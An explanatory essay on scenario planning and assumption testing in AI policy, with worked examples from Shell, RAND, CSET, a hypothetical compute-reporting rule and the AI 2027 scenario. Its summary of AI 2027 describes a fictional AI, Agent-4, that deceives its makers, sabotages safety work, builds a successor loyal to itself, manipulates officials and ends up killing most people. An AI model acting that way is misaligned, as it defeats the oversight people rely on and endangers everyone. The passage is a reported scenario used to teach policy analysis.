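# Scenario planning and single-scenario bets in AI policy: finding the assumptions behind a recommendation

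## Forecasts, scenarios and the policies built on them

Scenario planning is a group of methods for judging a plan against several possible futures instead of only the one that seems most likely. Military strategists and oil companies developed it in the decades after the Second World War, and it has since spread to AI policy. Much of the advice governments receive about AI (build data centres, restrict chip exports, negotiate a treaty, leave the industry alone) is right only under certain assumptions about how fast AI improves, how easily rivals can copy it, and whether governments can check what they need to. These assumptions are often unstated, so anyone judging the advice must first work out what they are.

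### A government buys data centres

A government might consider putting public money into data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI systems. It makes a profit if demand for the chips' processing power, called compute, keeps growing, but is left with half-empty buildings and ageing chips if demand flattens.

A forecast states what will probably happen, ideally with a probability and a date, such as "there is a 70 per cent chance that demand for compute will at least double by 2030". A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, and it need not be the most likely. In one scenario, AI firms find that larger systems keep selling, so they outbid each other for computing capacity and pay whatever the state charges to lease it. In another, engineers learn to get the same results from a tenth of the compute, and the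 firms let their leases lapse. A recommendation is advice to act, in this case that the government spend money on that capacity. An assumption is a condition that must hold for the recommendation to have its claimed effect. Here, the assumption is that demand will exceed private supply until the government has recovered its money.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the programme costs 10 billion and the data centres are worth 16 billion if demand grows and 3 billion if it stalls. The government would gain 6 billion or lose 7 billion, so it would break even on average if the chance of growth were 7 in 13, or about 54 per cent. A minister who puts that chance at 80 per cent has a decent case for spending, while one who puts it at 40 per cent has none. A minister who has read only the growth scenario may not notice that the decision depends on a probability at all.

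A single-scenario bet is a policy chosen because it does well in one scenario, without a check of how it does in others. People usually arrive at one by small steps, none of them dishonest. An analyst writes that demand could keep growing, and makes the possibility concrete with dates, megawatts and the behaviour of named firms. A colleague asks what the government ought to do in that world, and the reasonable answer is to build early. The minister then reads that the country will need five more gigawatts by 2030 and should start now. "Could" has become "will", though nobody argued for the change. The bet may still be a good one (it is if the scenario is 80 per cent likely), but none of the people involved can know that.

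### Kahn and Wack

The practice of writing detailed scenarios to guide decisions owes much to Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. Kahn used invented sequences of events to get officials to think through wars they found too terrible to think about.

Pierre Wack, an economist at the French arm of the oil company Shell, knew Kahn's approach and wondered what it could do for a business. Harvard Business Review (2013) credits him and his colleague Ted Newland with defining scenario planning at Shell. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so people come to trust them in calm years, and they fail at the turning points, when whole strategies go out of date. His example was a large and well-regarded oil company that published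 a range for future world oil demand in 1978. By 1984 actual demand was far outside that range. Anyone who orders refineries or data centres based on such a range takes the same risk.

Shell's early scenarios combined obvious uncertainties, such as whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and managers could not see how to use them. In September 1972 Wack's team tried a different approach, with two families of scenarios. In one, oil supply broke down around 1975 and prices rose steeply. The other showed what would have to be true for business to go on as usual, and included a scenario the team called the "three miracles". First, Shell would have to find enormous new reserves in every oil province at once, though its own exploration staff gave each province only a 30 per cent chance. (With just three provinces, and finds independent of one another, the chance of success in all of them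 is under 3 per cent.) Second, the producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, even if they had no use for the extra revenue. Third, there could be no war, accident or surge in demand, because no spare capacity would be left anywhere. The scenario showed managers what they had been assuming when they expected expansion to continue.

Even so, by Wack's own count, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. He concluded that the goal should be "changing the image of reality in the heads of critical decision makers" rather than producing a good document. The oil embargo of October 1973 then persuaded the rest of Shell's decision makers. This account is weak evidence that scenarios predict better than forecasts, because it comes largely from Wack himself and his 1972 scenarios put the shock two years too late. According to Harvard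 Business Review, prediction was never really the purpose of scenarios. Shell's success is also hard to copy, as strategy+business reports that most companies that write scenarios struggle to turn them into decisions.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario in AI policy is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how superintelligence (AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) could arrive before the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, discarding drafts and starting over.

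The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. A multiplier measures the speed-up. At 1.5, the company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September, when a week brings roughly a year of progress. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of the models, and China's leading developer stays within a few months of OpenBrain from then on. By September the newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, but it has developed goals that differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. The safety team finds signs of sabotage, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. In October a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to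 keep using Agent-4, with the Chinese project two months behind.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and the successor wins the trust of politicians and generals. In 2029 it strikes a bargain with its Chinese counterpart that humans on both sides mistake for a peace deal. The resulting joint system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against carrying on. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, establishes that Agent-4 has been lying, shuts it down and trains weaker models whose reasoning people can read in plain English. The President moves most of five rival firms' compute to OpenBrain, and the United States and China agree on a treaty in July 2028. Humanity survives and prospers, but a very small group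 of people controls the AI.

For a planner, the two endings of AI 2027 are more similar than they look. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the second from roughly the same premises as the first, and the endings share nearly everything outside the committee's control: research that speeds itself up enormously, a rival close behind, and an AI that deceives its makers. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in one and in April 2028 in the other. Testing a policy against both endings shows how it fares under two decisions in the same world, but not how it would fare if AI made research three times faster and the speedup never grew beyond that.

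The website for *AI 2027* states that "our goal is predictive accuracy" and that the text is not a recommendation. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Its authors called their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than what follows, and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. They also thought that the developments they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. A law that takes two years to draft would be ready comfortably early if those developments took five years, but would come too late to be of use if they took about ten weeks.

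The title has also caused trouble. In November 2025 the authors added a note, "to prevent misunderstandings", that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. The difference matters a lot for policy. A forecaster can give 2027 a 15 per cent chance (an invented figure), higher than for any other year, and still think it 85 per cent likely that the event will happen in another year or never.

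*AI 2027* was read well beyond the AI field. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended it for helping readers notice important questions, while adding that nobody has a crystal ball. Scott Alexander, the co-author who had rewritten the text to make it lively, presented it to his blog's large readership in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read it and that it drew considerable attention among researchers and in the media. These accounts show that people noticed the scenario, but they are little help in judging whether it changed any government decision.

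Policy advice soon followed the forecast. The authors had announced that they would publish recommendations separately, and that these would look quite different from either ending. The 2025 posts listed in AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* include "What you can do about AI 2027" and "Early US policy priorities for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work), and the group has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Keeping the documents separate was good practice, but it does not settle whether the advice would also suit a future that the authors think less likely, and readers with one vivid story in mind will find it hard to ask that question.

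### Why the problem is worse in AI

Most policy rests on some guess about the future, which usually does little harm. If informed people broadly agree on what is coming, a government can plan for the forecast. If they disagree but the remedy is quick, it can wait and see. In AI, informed people disagree widely, and many remedies are slow.

Informed people differ by decades on when advanced AI will arrive. More data of the usual kind will not quickly resolve the disagreement, because forecasters like to start from how often similar events have happened, and there is no record of earlier transitions to advanced AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that argues for scenario planning in AI governance, points to a tournament in which specialists and forecasters with strong records debated the risk of extinction from AI for months. They had an incentive to persuade each other, but the two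 groups finished about as far apart as they began. Convergence Analysis still sees a place for forecasting and would use scenarios to find out which questions are worth forecasting, since a disagreement matters to a government only if the answer would change what it should do.

Shell's planners worked with two typical delays: five years to bring a new oil facility into service and fifteen to pay it off. They wrote scenarios in which the oil shock came five or fifteen years late, to see how much the company would regret having prepared. Laws can also be delayed. The European Union has postponed the high-risk obligations of its AI Act by 16 months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In *AI 2027*, about the same amount of time passes between the summer of 2026, when China is only beginning to take the race seriously, and the arrival of superintelligence.

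So governments have to start on some measures before they know whether they will need them. One response is to choose measures that are worth having either way. IFP, an American think tank, proposes near-term policies that would bring benefits even if AI never automates AI research in the way IFP fears. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes a similar approach. It says that its preferred way of pacing AI research will be impossible without preparation now, but that the benefits of pacing may not outweigh the downsides. It therefore recommends steps that would do little damage if the worry proved wrong. This approach is roughly the opposite of a single-scenario bet, but it rules out measures that have large downsides and help only in the dangerous future, even if that future is likely enough, or bad enough, to justify them.

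### The order of work

Choosing sensibly between a bet and a hedge takes five steps, and the data centres can serve for all of them.

1. List the assumptions. Demand has to grow, private firms have to build too little on their own, the electricity connections have to arrive on time, and the chips have to stay useful until they have paid for themselves.
2. Test them. Some could fail without much harm to the plan, and some are very unlikely to fail. The effort should go to those that are both shaky and essential, and to whatever evidence bears on them.
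3. Build alternatives. Each serious way for the plan to fail suggests another scenario: better algorithms cut the demand for compute, or private firms overbuild and rents collapse.
4. Compare interventions in every scenario, including some that nobody has proposed yet. The government could, for instance, buy only the land and the grid connections now and leave the chips for later.
5. Prepare to change course. The government decides in advance which observation, perhaps a year of falling rents for compute, would make it stop, and it builds in stages so that stopping is still possible when the time comes.

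## How to list the assumptions of a recommendation

The assumptions behind the data centres were easy to see because one investor was spending money and hoping to get it back. Most proposals for governing AI have more parts. A law might require companies to test their models, auditors to check the tests and an agency to punish failures, and it works only if all of them can do their jobs. Someone who simply asks what assumptions such a law depends on will usually name the ones people are already arguing about. Two methods allow a more thorough search. One is to break the proposal into parts and examine how they fit together. The other is to start from the wording of the plan and work out what kind of world would make it sensible.

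### Splitting a proposal into parts

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, developed the method of taking proposals apart at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They begin with four questions:

- Why govern? The answer is the goal, such as preventing a catastrophe.
- What to govern? This is the area the proposal covers, such as the training of the largest models.
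- Who governs? These are the people and bodies with a job to do.
- How to govern? These are the tools, such as licences, audits or reports.

Checking how the answers fit together reveals the assumptions. Comparing "who" with "how" tests whether this actor can use this tool. Comparing "how" with "why" and "what" tests whether the tool would reach the goal even if the actor used it well. These checks should be kept separate because a proposal can pass one and fail the other. For example, developers can already put watermarks (hidden marks that identify content as AI-made) into what their systems produce, but researchers dispute how well the marks hold up in practice. The goal also needs its own check of whether the risk is worth the effort and who should have the main responsibility for overseeing it.

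Narayanan and colleagues tried the method on five American proposals:

- OpenAI's description of its own approach to the risks of advanced AI, from October 2023
- "Zero Trust AI Governance", which three civil society groups published in August 2023
- "Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper by 24 scholars
- SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024
- a short framework against extreme risks that four US senators released in April 2024

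All five depended on standards for managing risk, on developers, users and government sharing information, and on companies disclosing some information about how they develop AI. Four of the five needed a government with enough skilled staff for technical work such as setting standards. Four also needed outside auditors with enough capacity and access to do their work, developers able to turn general guidance into practice, and some way to spot risks before they caused harm.

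The proposals had much less in common in their techniques. Only two or three relied on preventing model theft, on watermarking, on tracing a harm back to the AI system that caused it, or on monitoring who uses large amounts of compute, and they were not always the same ones. Only OpenAI's proposal left most oversight to industry. Only SB-1047 required a complete "off switch", meaning that developers could fully shut down a model and owners of computing clusters could cut off a customer. Proposals with the same goal were not much closer in their techniques. The scholars' proposal and SB-1047 both started from the danger of catastrophe, but the scholars wanted the government to license models, which the bill did not require.

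An assumption is not more likely to be true because four proposals share it. Narayanan and colleagues cite research showing that auditors often lack independence and work to poorly defined standards, so most of the proposals depended on an auditing industry that did not yet properly exist. They conclude that a government can usefully build up such shared prerequisites before it chooses among the proposals. This is sensible advice, but they also point out that a government that adopts several proposals at once may overload the same auditors. An assumption that is reasonable for each proposal alone can therefore be false when the proposals are adopted together.

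The study has limits that will also affect anyone who copies its method. It does not cover when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures, and it is often unclear whether their writers thought a condition already held or expected it to hold later. A blank cell in the tables comparing the proposals means only that a proposal does not address the point, but it is easy to misread as disagreement. For example, the civil society groups and the scholars did not address whether developers can prevent the theft of models, perhaps because they thought the problem unimportant or thought nobody would solve it for a long time. Five proposals, all American, also cannot represent all of industry, academia or government.

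Some entries in the tables are also barely assumptions. "Whistleblower protections for employees are necessary" nearly restates the recommendation. An analyst has to go one step further to reach the underlying assumption, which is that employees will know about dangerous practices and will come forward if the law protects them.

### Reading a plan for the world it needs

RAND developed the older method, assumption-based planning, for the US Army around 1990, when the Army was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true and whether people regard it as a fact. For example, "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" sounds like a fact, even though somebody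 inferred the number from indirect evidence.

RAND's method deals mostly with conditions outside the plan. Iley and Bil note in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase* that it is aimed at what the future may bring, not at how well planners hope the plan will perform. It therefore complements CSET's method. Planners can use CSET's method to check whether an agency could do its job, and RAND's questions to check whether that job will still be the right one as the world changes.

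Assumption-based planning begins by finding a plan's assumptions and then picking out the ones that could cause trouble. Analysts first look for sentences about what the organisation will do, especially those that express a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful because an army could have stressed defence, so an analyst can ask what it must believe about its enemies to prefer attack. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is much less useful, since no army would plan to produce the worst. Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), a summary of Dewar's later book, adds the word "must" as a cue. "Will" tends to show what planners believe about the world, and "must" what they believe about their own abilities and constraints. Laws are full of "must", and each one is worth examining. If developers must report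 a dangerous fault within three days, somebody believes that they can detect one that quickly.

It also helps to try writing every measure in the form "The world will be like this, therefore we will do that." If nobody can fill in the first half, the measure is either pointless or based on an unstated belief. The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning* uses the term "ghost scenario" for the unseen future in which a plan would be a good one. A plan has a ghost scenario when someone bets on a single scenario without realizing it.

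A published list of assumptions is likely to leave out important ones. For the Army project, the RAND team read the documents behind a new doctrine, interviewed the people who had written them, and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Dewar and colleagues later judged that, among the examples they had published, only the implicit assumptions were arguably important. This is one case, judged by the team that ran it, but a plausible explanation is that people write down the assumptions they have already thought about. People also leave out some assumptions because they are awkward to raise. The Army's document rested on the assumption that there would still be a separate Army in fifteen years, which its writers could hardly have questioned openly.

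People who did not write the plan are good at finding what the planners missed. Dewar, in *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, the opening chapter of his 2002 book, suggests giving newcomers the list with a note that these are all the important assumptions the planners could think of, so that the newcomers will add whatever seems too obvious to mention. Chatham House, a British policy institute, also suggests they ask whose interests an assumption serves. A chip maker's forecast of demand for chips may be accurate, but the firm has little reason to look for ways the forecast could be wrong.

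### The negation test

By this point the list is usually too long to be useful. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 2*, part of a government manual on thinking about the future, warns that workshop participants can easily produce many assumptions but may struggle to tell which are central.

To identify the important assumptions, the RAND team negates each one and asks whether the plan would have to change significantly. The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had put a great deal of money and effort into preparing for it. But its plan of operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was unimportant by this test. The Army also expected its long-range weapons to work against future enemies, and the plan would be in serious trouble if they did not. Dewar later replaced "important" with "load-bearing" as the term for an assumption whose failure would force a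 significant change in the plan. The new term avoids suggesting that working with allies does not matter.

Chatham House gives an AI example. If a policy succeeds only if the performance of AI systems keeps growing in a straight line, its supporters should work out what harm or loss the policy would cause if performance flattened. DPMC, the department that serves New Zealand's prime minister, teaches civil servants a similar test, in which they reverse every assumption on their list to generate new ideas. But the reversal has to be realistic. If the assumption is "the agency will understand the reports", the agency is more likely to understand them nine months late than not at all, so the test should check whether the plan would still work with that delay.

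The other property to look for is vulnerability, which means that plausible events could break the assumption within the plan's lifetime. Dewar illustrates the difference with a dinner for two. The assumption that the other person is free that evening is load-bearing whoever they are, but it is much more vulnerable for a first date than for a spouse's birthday. Almost any assumption could fail given unlimited time, so a plan needs an end date before anyone can judge how vulnerable its assumptions are.

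This step is about what could happen, though it is easy to ask what will happen instead. In the Cold War, American plans depended on keeping large forces in Europe. An enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Americans to leave, or voters at home could have demanded a withdrawal. The threat could also have disappeared, as it did, though planners would not have picked that as the most plausible change. To get away from extrapolation, the RAND team asked experts to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. They had to guess what the Army was now for, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Sixteen people began and fourteen finished all three rounds. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible, and the team matched these with the Army's assumptions to find the ones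 that could fail.

The rest of RAND's method is to watch the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, protect them, and prepare for their failure. Iley and Bil describe a similar screen from project management, based on whether an assumption could prove false and whether that would affect the project. Assumptions judged safe stay on file, and the project team rechecks them at every review. RAND's method has no explicit step for such reviews, which is a gap when the subject changes as fast as AI.

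It is hard to say how well this works. Dewar admits that nobody can directly count the surprises a method has prevented, so he offers cases instead. In 2000 his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to require the economic boom to continue. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Such cases show that the method can reveal assumptions that competent people have missed. But they come from Dewar, who developed the method, and they do not show that it finds more than sceptical colleagues would in a review of the same length.

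### A rule about large training runs

SB-1047 and the senators' framework both used a compute threshold to decide which models to cover. A simple hypothetical rule of this kind would require any developer who plans to train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute to tell a government agency before training begins, and to send the agency safety test results before releasing the model.

The goal (why) is to warn the government of dangerous AI systems early enough for it to act. The rule covers the largest training runs (what). Developers submit reports and the agency reads them (who). The tools are the threshold, the notice and the test results (how). Five years is a reasonable lifetime for the rule, since a legislature would probably want to revisit it by then.

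The table lists ten assumptions, sorted by kind. The last two columns are judgements, and a reader may well disagree with some of them.

| Assumption | Kind | If it is false | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tracks risk: the most dangerous models are those that take the most compute to train | Technical | The agency receives reports about the wrong models | Yes | Yes |
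| Developers can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts | Technical | Some notices arrive late, and the agency sets the threshold a little lower | No | No |
| Models do not become much more dangerous after the tests | Technical | The agency's information is soon out of date | Yes | Yes |
| Only a few companies train models this large | Economic | More reports arrive, and the agency hires staff or raises the threshold | No | Yes |
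| Reporting costs little compared with training | Economic | The government simplifies the forms or pays part of the cost | No | No |
| Developers gain little by splitting up training runs or moving them abroad | Economic | The companies most worth watching drop out of view | Yes | Yes |
| The agency can find out who has failed to report | Institutional | Only honest companies report | Yes | Probably not, while such runs need very large data centres |
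| The agency can read the reports: its staff understand what the test results mean | Institutional | Warnings sit unread or misunderstood | Yes | Yes |
| Ministers will act on an alarming report | Political | The government is warned and does nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Later governments keep the rule and fund the agency | Political | Reporting stops or becomes a formality | Yes | Yes |

Sorting assumptions by kind is useful because different people can check different entries. Engineers can measure whether smaller models are catching up with larger ones, and economists can work out what a company would save by training abroad. An official who knows the agency's salaries can judge whether it will keep its specialists, and someone who knows the legislature can judge the political assumptions. The kinds overlap (splitting up a training run is a technical trick with an economic motive), so a rough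 sorting is enough. Value judgements, such as whether government or industry ought to oversee AI, are better kept on a separate list because measurement can't settle them.

The assumption that compute tracks risk gets the most attention in debates about such rules, and the evidence for it needs a separate examination. Other assumptions are easier to miss, and checking how each part of the proposal connects to the next helps find them. The agency can use the reports only if its staff can interpret them, which requires the government expertise that four of CSET's five proposals relied on. The reports, in turn, serve the goal only if ministers act on them. The rule as written only produces information, so unless someone has the power and the will to delay a release, the dangerous system comes out even though the government was warned.

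Whether an assumption is load-bearing depends on the goal, so it makes sense to write the goal down first. If the legislature only wanted a few years of statistics to help it draft a better law, it would hardly matter whether ministers acted on any particular report. The table would also change if the threshold could move. SB-1047 would have let a state agency update its definition of the models covered from 2027. A movable threshold makes the rule less dependent on today's relation between compute and danger, but it adds the assumption that officials will move it in time while companies lobby them to set it higher. Dewar observes that planning often introduces new assumptions in this way, so a revised proposal needs a new list of assumptions.

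### When everything has to hold at once

Six of the ten assumptions in the table are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Suppose that each of these has an 85 per cent chance of holding for five years, and that they are independent, so that the failure of one makes no other more or less likely to fail. The figures are invented. The chance that all six hold is then

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38

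or 38 per cent. A rule that looks fairly safe at every single point will more likely than not lose at least one of its supports. To have an 85 per cent chance of keeping all six, each would need a chance of more than 97 per cent. This is why an expert who finds each step of a proposal plausible may still be far too confident about the whole.

The assumptions are probably not independent, though. A government that cares about AI will pay for skilled staff, keep the rule in force and act on what it learns, while one that does not care may fail at all three. If such links are strong, the failures come together, which leaves more futures in which nothing fails. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of a supportive political climate in which each assumption holds with a probability of 95 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of a hostile one in which that falls to 45 per cent. Each assumption still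 has an 85 per cent chance overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45), but the chance that all six hold is now

0.8 × 0.95⁶ + 0.2 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.59

This is a generous case, since politics has little influence on whether compute tracks risk. Links can also work the other way, so that what helps one assumption hurts another. A low threshold, for example, catches more of the dangerous models but gives the agency more reports to read. If each of the six assumptions has an 85 per cent chance of holding and nothing else is known, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if no two ever fail together, to 85 per cent, if they always fail together. The 38 per cent figure is a useful warning, but it is not an estimate until someone has considered how the assumptions are linked.

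The calculation also counts the rule as useless if any assumption fails, but a rule often still does some good when one does. For example, if the agency reads the reports slowly, it may miss one dangerous model and catch the next. In the earlier example with six independent assumptions, the rule might deliver its full benefit if all of them hold, half if exactly one fails, and nothing if two or more fail. The chances of these outcomes are about 38, 40 and 22 per cent, so on average the rule would deliver 58 per cent of its full benefit. That may be enough for a cheap rule, but it would be a poor result for a measure that does serious damage when it only half works, such as a treaty that restricts those who comply while those who cheat move ahead.

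The same arithmetic can help improve a proposal. Suppose an outside laboratory also reads the reports, again with an 85 per cent chance of doing so competently, and its failures are independent of the agency's. Both then fail only about 2 per cent of the time, and the chance that the whole rule holds up rises from 38 to 43 per cent. A bare list of assumptions does not distinguish a backup like this, which raises the chance of success, from an additional step that must also succeed, which lowers it.

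### Why long lists mislead

Anyone can make a proposal look hopeless by splitting its assumptions into smaller ones. "The agency can read the reports" might become three assumptions: it hires specialists, it keeps them, and they understand the tests. If these are independent and each is 85 per cent likely, the chance that all three are true is 61 per cent, although nothing about the agency has changed. If 85 per cent was right for the original assumption, the three smaller ones should average about 95 per cent each. People seldom make that adjustment, because 85 per cent sounds like a modest doubt about any assumption, large or small. Even twenty independent assumptions that are each 99 per cent likely have only an 82 per cent chance of all being true.

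One remedy is to estimate the probability of each assumption given that the earlier ones hold. For the ministers, this means estimating how likely they are to act when a competent agency has just shown them an alarming result. That probability may well be higher than the probability that they act in general. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that all the assumptions hold, whether or not they are independent.

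A short list has the opposite problem, since it may be short only because nobody looked very hard. Dewar and colleagues prefer to keep too many assumptions at first, though they concede that 2,000 would clearly be too many. If the list has to shrink, they would drop the assumptions with the lowest risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing, and they want the organisation's leaders to take part in that decision. The Lateral Lens would carry only two or three assumptions forward. An analyst can follow both pieces of advice by keeping the full list on file and working in detail on a few entries. However, an assumption dropped because its failure seemed far-fetched may be the one that fails, as did the assumption behind the Army's plans in Europe that the Soviet threat would continue.

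It is also unfair to multiply the probabilities of ten assumptions behind the reporting rule without doing the same, in equal detail, for the alternative. Without the rule, the government would learn about dangerous models only if companies chose to tell it, and officials would still have to understand what they were told and ministers to act on it.

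## Testing a proposal by writing out one scenario in full

The table of assumptions for the reporting rule includes the agency's ability to read the reports and the ministers' willingness to act on them, but it has no dates, so it doesn't show whether a warning would arrive in time for anyone to use it. A quick way to find out is to write the rule's first year or so as a story, month by month.

### Two questions at every step

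This exercise, scenario scrutiny, takes its name from the AI Futures Project's October 2025 post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The group was then following up *AI 2027* with a scenario of how the US government should act. It had come to think that many proposals for handling advanced AI stop looking workable when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Unlike scenario planning, which explores several futures and prepares for each, scenario scrutiny tests and strengthens one plan. The writer assumes the government has adopted the proposal and works forward from there.

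At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its limits and what the others are doing. If a company in the story could gain by evading a rule but doesn't, the writer must either have it evade the rule or explain why it doesn't.

In one invented scenario for the reporting rule, a developer tells the agency in March 2028 that it is about to train a very large model, and training ends in August. The rule requires test results before release, but the developer is in no hurry to release the model because, for now, it makes more money by using it to write code for its own researchers. It uses the model in-house for five months and sends the agency nothing. In January 2029 it files results showing that the model can break into power stations' control systems. The developer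 chose the tests, and had little reason to look for further dangers once it had enough to file. The agency takes six weeks to understand the results, the minister discovers that the law gives her no power to delay the release, and it goes ahead.

The list of ten assumptions already covered the slow agency and the passive minister, but not the five months of private use, which are hard to miss once the story has dates. The legislature could fix this fairly simply by requiring test results before in-house use as well.

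Sometimes writing out one more step is enough to test a proposal. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, does this with two popular proposals. An American Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense to someone who wants the United States to lead, but it might provoke China into a race and make the world less stable. A moratorium until developers can control the technology addresses the danger of an AI escaping control, but it might let China or another country get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. Neither objection is decisive, because each depends on something that only might happen, and the writer would have to follow up that possibility in turn.

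### What a story can expose

The AI Futures Project lists six weaknesses in proposals that writing out a scenario can reveal. It admits it oversimplified the proposals it uses as examples, so they are more useful for understanding the method than as evidence against anyone's actual position.

Writing out a scenario can reveal that a proposal contains little beyond an appeal to values nobody opposes. For example, someone might call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI. To write the scenario, they would have to decide who owns the data centres, how the member countries vote and what happens when one wants to leave. They may find they had no plan beyond approving of democracy, or they may fill in the details and end up with a real proposal.

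Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. For example, a paper might recommend that governments respond to AGI with retraining programmes, as they did before, because automation has usually made societies richer and displaced workers have moved into new kinds of jobs. If AI can do all office work, office workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human being. The writer then has to ask whether there are enough of these jobs, and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do the manual ones. In this scenario, retraining fails because AI can also take the jobs people are retraining for. The analogy may still hold if AI automates only some tasks.

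A plan can also leave out what happens after its goal is reached. Many AI strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the AI Futures Project quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks "Then what?" If China is a year behind, the United States has a year to use its lead. It could sabotage the Chinese projects by hacking them, press the United Nations for a ban on rival systems, sell China a licence, or enjoy fast growth until China catches up. These policies differ greatly, as do their risks, and the goal of winning the race leaves open which one the government would pursue.

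Optimistic assumptions often take the form of an actor who, for no clear reason, ignores its own incentives. The AI Futures Project's example is an international agreement on AI safety between countries that would otherwise be racing, and would therefore be looking for ways out of it. A small calculation shows what the writer of such a story has to explain. Suppose, with invented values, that each of two countries gains 3 if both keep an agreement to pause. A country that carries on in secret gains 5 if nobody notices, and loses 5 if the other side finds out and retaliates. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

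5 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 5 − 10p

This is more than 3 whenever p is below 0.2. A writer whose scenario has countries keeping their word has therefore assumed that inspectors would catch a cheat at least one time in five, and should explain how. The AI Futures Project also recommends asking "what if?" questions about a finished story. For example, what if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator? What if progress is slower than expected, and China has time to build its own chip supply chain?

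The AI Futures Project found an inconsistency of this kind while drafting *AI 2040: Plan A*. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either country had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach without technology for verifying it, and that much of this technology did not exist. They therefore added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, a crash programme named after the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines. The discovery also changed what the group wanted governments to do straight away.

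This is the best evidence in the post that the method works, because it is the only example in which a story changed a real plan. It is also a single case, reported by the people who invented the method. A checklist might have found the same gap, since comparing "who" with "how" would have led someone to ask whether inspectors had any tools. The story also showed that the programme had to start well before the treaty it was meant to support.

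### Liability in a race between two developers

The last weakness on the list is that a proposal may miss the main problem. The AI Futures Project's example is liability. Liability law makes whoever causes harm pay for it, and under strict liability they pay even if they were careful. Suppose Congress had imposed strict liability on the leading AI developers in 2026, and events then followed *AI 2027* up to October 2027, when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain could lose control of its AI if it continues, but shutting Agent-4 down means giving up its lead over its Chinese rival.

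The law may have prevented some risky product releases by then, but it helps little with this decision. Agent-4 has been working inside the company, so there may be no injured outsider to bring a case. If Agent-4 then acts as it does in the "race" ending, no court will be left to award damages.

Liability works best for accidents that a company could survive paying for, and it can fail to deter harms well short of human extinction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company expects to earn 5 billion from a release that has a 2 per cent chance of causing 400 billion of damage. The expected damage is 8 billion, so a company that had to pay in full would hold back. But a company worth 100 billion cannot pay more than that, so its expected bill is only 2 billion and it goes ahead.

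The AI Futures Project concedes that someone worried about a different danger could reasonably reject the test. If the main worry is misuse, such as criminals using a public model to plan attacks, the courts will still be working afterwards, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to prevent the harm. Supporters of liability can also say that it was only meant to solve part of the problem. The group accepts this and says its method is most useful for grand plans. For a modest measure, it suggests finding a story in which the measure makes a difference, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to change their main forecast to reach it. It objects to people who expect a race and an AI with the wrong goals but propose liability anyway.

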